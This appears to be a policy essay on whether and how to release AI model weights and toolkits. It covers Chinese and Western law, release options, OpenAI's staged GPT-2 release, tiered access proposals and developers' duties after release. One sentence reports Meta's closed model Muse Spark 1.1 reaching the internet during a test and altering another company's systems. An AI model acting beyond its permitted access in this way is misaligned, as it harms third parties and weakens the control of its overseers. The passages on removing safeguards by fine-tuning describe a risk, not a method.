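Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. The government evidently did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to block a release, because the authorities already monitor the platforms where dissidents would have to organize. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems a more likely trigger. GLM-5.3's weights came out after Webster wrote this, and the export controls that China proposed in October suggest that the government's view of the risks may be changing.

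This policy doesn't appear in a model's license, so a foreign builder who plans to depend on future Chinese models should watch official export decisions as well as announcements from Moonshot or Alibaba.

### Should the law treat open and closed models alike?

MacCarthy argues that the law should cover open models as well as closed ones, because either kind can do harm. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. It would be strange to give that version less scrutiny, since Meta would be unable to switch it off once the weights were public.

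Opponents say that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it, but he understates the difference, since a closed model's developer can refuse a fine-tuning request. Even so, reviewers can assess an open model without relying on its safeguards by using a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

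A review also needs consequences, such as a ban on published weights. Many people think a ban would be unenforceable, but MacCarthy points out that most users get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. This argument is more convincing for K3, which needs about 24 data-center chips, than for a model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore computers and proposes cooperation with China, starting with narrow shared concerns such as biological weapons.

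Two articles in Just Security argue against broad restrictions. One argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. It favors judging each model separately. The other argues that shutting down American open-weight development would lead the rest of the world to use Chinese models. Both arguments are compatible with testing the few most capable models before release, which would not affect most open developers.

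The same rules can burden some developers more than others. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) sees no reason to favor or penalize open-source business models, but warns that complicated rules are harder to follow for volunteers with no company behind them. The AI Act partly addresses this by exempting ordinary open models, but not the most capable ones, from some of the paperwork. This division seems sensible, but it depends on a compute threshold that could miss a model like GLM-5.3.

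### Does any law restrict toolkits?

None of the laws or bills above would restrict the publication of a general-purpose framework like PyTorch. In January 2020 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to export a narrower kind of AI software, certain programs for training neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. The exclusion for published software still applied.

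A broad rule could affect toolkits by accident. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* notes that people on several continents often maintain open-source frameworks together, and warns that vague export controls could divide these contributors. If Americans needed a license to discuss unpublished code with foreign colleagues, for example, a framework's development could suffer even though anyone could still download it.

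The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law or policy | Publishing a toolkit | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duty to help makers of high-risk systems, if the license is free and open source | Copyright policy and training summary for general-purpose models; more documentation if the license does not qualify; safety duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
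| US export rules | Exempt once public, except for some encryption and gun-making software | Exempt once public; the 2025 control covered only unpublished weights and no longer exists |
| US voluntary safety review | Not covered | Apparently not covered |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act from January 2027 | No duties | Safety framework and incident reports, mainly for large companies with models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
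| Bills in Congress | No restriction on general-purpose frameworks | Possible approval before release, liability or power to block a model; none is law |
| China | Official encouragement | Official encouragement, but the government can stop a release and has proposed export controls |

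## Choosing how to release

For most releases the law leaves the choice to the developer, who has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | Who gains the ability to build | What the developer can still change | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit only | People who already have chips, data and staff | Later versions | Most people still have no model |
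| Data and recipe, no weights | People who can pay for pretraining | Later versions | Everyone has to repeat the training, and the resulting models have no safeguards unless someone adds them |
| Small weights, with the largest withheld | Students, start-ups and anyone with a laptop | Everything about the largest model | Research on a small model may not apply to a large one |
| Staged release | The same people as a full release, but in steps | Whether and when to take the next step | Some dangers may appear only in the largest model |
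| Delay until equal capability is public | Everyone, but later | Everything until the release | The least careful developer sets the date |
| Approved researchers only | People the developer picks | Who has access, if the developer hosts the model | The developer may pick friendly researchers, and downloaded weights can leak |
| Paid access through an interface | Anyone who can pay, within the developer's limits | The model, its price, its safeguards and who may use it | Builders can't inspect the weights, or keep the model if the developer withdraws it |

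If a model is dangerous, publishing its data and recipe without the weights only stops people who can't afford the training. That includes most criminal groups but not a hostile government. The option makes more sense for research, because outsiders can examine what the developer did.

Waiting for someone else to publish an equally capable model works for one developer, but if every developer waited, nobody would publish.

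Approval works much better when the developer hosts the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that a developer can revoke hosted access but can't fully monitor whether approved users pass on weights they have downloaded. If each of n recipients has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

That is 22 percent for 50 recipients and 92 percent for 500. Hosting doesn't fully prevent leaks either. Stability AI planned to host Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

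Restricting a release also requires someone to choose the users. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). A volunteer who maintains a widely used software library might need the same help but not be on the list. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

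### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI combined several of these options in 2019. On February 14 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that it had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

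In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions over time so that people could study each one before the next came out. It also shared unreleased versions with selected partners.

| Released in 2019 | Weights | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
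| November 5 | 1.56 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The November date is from Synced (2019). OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, so older articles use those numbers. The scores come from a Cornell University survey of how believable people found each version's text.

In the survey, going from 355 million to 774 million weights raised the score by 0.65 points, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI said that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But OpenAI had raised the baseline for that comparison by releasing the 774-million-weight version itself. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, which had 355 million weights.

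Other results were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written, the detector would catch 9,500 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human posts, that would add 49,500, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be by people.

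By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is hard to interpret, because the delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been much use to a propagandist. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The head start was short. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others released larger models, because it wanted to give future developers a complete example to learn from. Some developers had already copied the approach. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their model Grover, and AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator.

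### How critics judged it

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Some thought OpenAI wanted publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that journalists had used the full model before independent researchers could, and that OpenAI had published a list of general dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment.

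EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker fixes it, and then publishing the flaw. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model.

Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia, another critic of withholding the model, told VentureBeat that it harmed students and researchers with the fewest resources but did little to stop malicious groups from replicating the work. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the decision slowed research on defenses more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text.

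The same article quotes supporters of the staged release. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group that included OpenAI, called it "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an Nvidia engineer, thought it had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but might show later developers that they had another option.

Huyen's view fits the evidence best. EFF's criticisms were fair in February, but by August researchers at four universities and institutes were studying the full model, which partly met EFF's demand for academic access. OpenAI's weakest point was its having little evidence of danger when it made the decision. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts this with Anthropic's decision in 2026, when Mythos Preview had already found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers.

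### The gradient of release

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, puts releases on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the data and code. As a release becomes more open, outsiders can study more of it and the developer has less control over it. Developers can separately choose to restrict access to approved people at several of these levels.

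The scale is useful for describing a release but gives no rule for choosing one. Solaiman says there is no clear standard for when a system is safe enough for broad release. The scale also mixes schedules with kinds of access. Staged release is a schedule. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and people could download every version it published. Neither a dataset nor a toolkit published without a model has an obvious place on the scale.

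In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) also ask whether people can afford and use what is available. They consider resources such as chips and money, the technical skill people need, and whether the model is useful to them, for example in their own language. Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 is free to download, but they calculate that running it locally takes at least eight H100s, or about $200,000 of chips. The same money would buy 12.5 billion output tokens from a hosted version, at the $16 per million they list. For most people, a closed model with a free chat page is more accessible than this open one.

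The extended scheme covers toolkits because it includes PyTorch and similar software among the tools that help people use models. A new toolkit can therefore widen access to weights that someone else published years ago.

The list still can't settle a decision, because almost every kind of access on it has both a benefit and a risk, and the paper gives no way to weigh them. For example, clearer documentation helps both students and attackers reproduce a model.

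### The tiered proposal

*Beyond the Binary* comes closer to a rule by making openness depend on tested risk:

- Anyone can download most models.
- If a model is above a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers can download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet their users.
- A wider group can experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.
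- If no arrangement makes a model safe enough, the developer does not release it.

The proposal leaves the thresholds for government AI safety institutes and domain experts to set, and acknowledges that the institutes have different priorities. Until they agree, two developers with identical test results could put their models in different tiers. The proposal also has no tier for toolkits.

In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against models that were already available, because that baseline is "a moving target". But they would judge whether a release is safe "under current conditions", which also change. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, though officials would have to update it as defenses improved.

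Some people will object to giving governments this power at all. Willison (2024) reports that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of GPT-2, later warned that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give power back. Clark still wanted governments to monitor how AI spreads and how capable it is becoming.

### Three decisions

A company that has written a library for training models across thousands of chips should publish the whole library under a permissive license. Renting 2,000 H100s costs about $142,000 a day at the price in the cost comparison, so almost anyone who could use the library could also pay engineers to write something similar. Vetting users would add little safety and would leave fewer people to find bugs.

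The decision would change if the library made expensive chips unnecessary. Software that could train a leading model on thousands of home computers would weaken chip controls and let far more people pretrain models. In that case, the company should ask outsiders to estimate how much training costs would fall before it publishes anything. A leading AI company might also hold back a library containing the methods behind its lead, since publishing them could help competitors catch up and make the race that worried Bostrom closer.

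The second case is a general-purpose language model with 7 billion weights that performs about as well as others of its size. Its developer should publish the weights, along with the recipe and any data it has the right to share. People can already download similar models, so staging the release would achieve little, and withholding the model would mainly hurt the student and the start-up.

The developer should still try to make the model dangerous before releasing it. A thousand fine-tuning runs of the size in the cost comparison would take about $860 of chip time, though experts to design and judge the tests would cost much more. If any fine-tuned version helped with a biological weapon more than existing open models do, the developer should keep the weights private. It should also keep them private if it found illegal images or private medical records in the training data. A small image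 generator would need a separate decision, because even a weak one can produce sexual images of real people.

The hardest case is a near-frontier model that is clearly better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Its developer should keep the weights private for now, since it can still publish them later but can't withdraw them once published. It should first give approved defenders hosted access, then later sell wider access with safeguards.

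Waiting has a cost, however. It is worthwhile if

p × L × r > B × t

where p is the chance that publishing now leads to serious attacks, L is the damage they would do, r is the share of that damage that waiting would prevent, B is the monthly benefit of open weights, and t is the number of months. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of $2 billion in damage, and waiting four months would prevent half of it. Waiting saves $100 million on average. If open weights are worth $10 million a month, it costs $40 million, so the developer should wait. But if defenders fix so few flaws in that time that waiting prevents only a tenth of the damage, it saves $20 million and is no longer worthwhile. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the example shows how much depends on whether defenders use the time.

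Anthropic put Mythos on general sale with added safeguards after two months. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treats this as a sign that the original alarm was exaggerated. That may be true, but a careful developer might also give defenders access first and then sell a safeguarded version to everyone else.

The developer should also approve smaller organizations in advance, so that safeguards don't block them during an attack the way they blocked Hugging Face.

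The developer would be justified in publishing the weights if software makers had fixed most of the flaws the model can find and users had installed the updates. Publishing would also be justified if an equally capable model were already public, although the developer should still apply a fixed limit of its own. Neither condition would be enough if the model could also help someone make a dangerous virus, because defenses would take too long.

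### Duties after release

The developer of a toolkit should give people a private way to report security flaws, so that it can issue a fix before attackers learn about them. EFF described this kind of disclosure, which suits toolkits because somebody can fix the flaws. Solaiman also recommends bounties, which pay outsiders for finding problems. The 2022 attack on PyTorch came through a package it depended on, so the developer has to protect the installation process as well as its own code.

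A toolkit also needs maintainers for as long as people rely on it. More than one person should be able to publish an urgent fix. If a company plans to stop paying for the work, it should announce this early and help others take over. If nobody takes over, the company should mark the project as unmaintained, because people will otherwise keep installing it.

A developer releasing weights should start with a model card that describes the training data, the known weaknesses and what happened when testers tried to remove the safeguards. The developer should update the card when outsiders find new problems.

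The developer also needs a public address where hosts, researchers and victims can report incidents, and should publish what it learns, leaving out details that would help attackers. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends that governments set up national systems for collecting and classifying AI incidents, in formats that other countries can use.

If a model turns out to be dangerous, sites like Hugging Face can stop offering it. Solaiman and colleagues note that this can limit malicious users' access, though it does not affect existing copies. The developer can also publish a safer successor that honest users want to switch to. It should run on the same hardware, do ordinary tasks at least as well and have a license that is no stricter. Builders who fine-tuned the old model will also need instructions for repeating the work on the new one.

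Criminals will keep the old version, so the developer should warn the people who have to defend against it. If the model is good at writing scam messages, for example, banks and email providers need to know what those messages look like.
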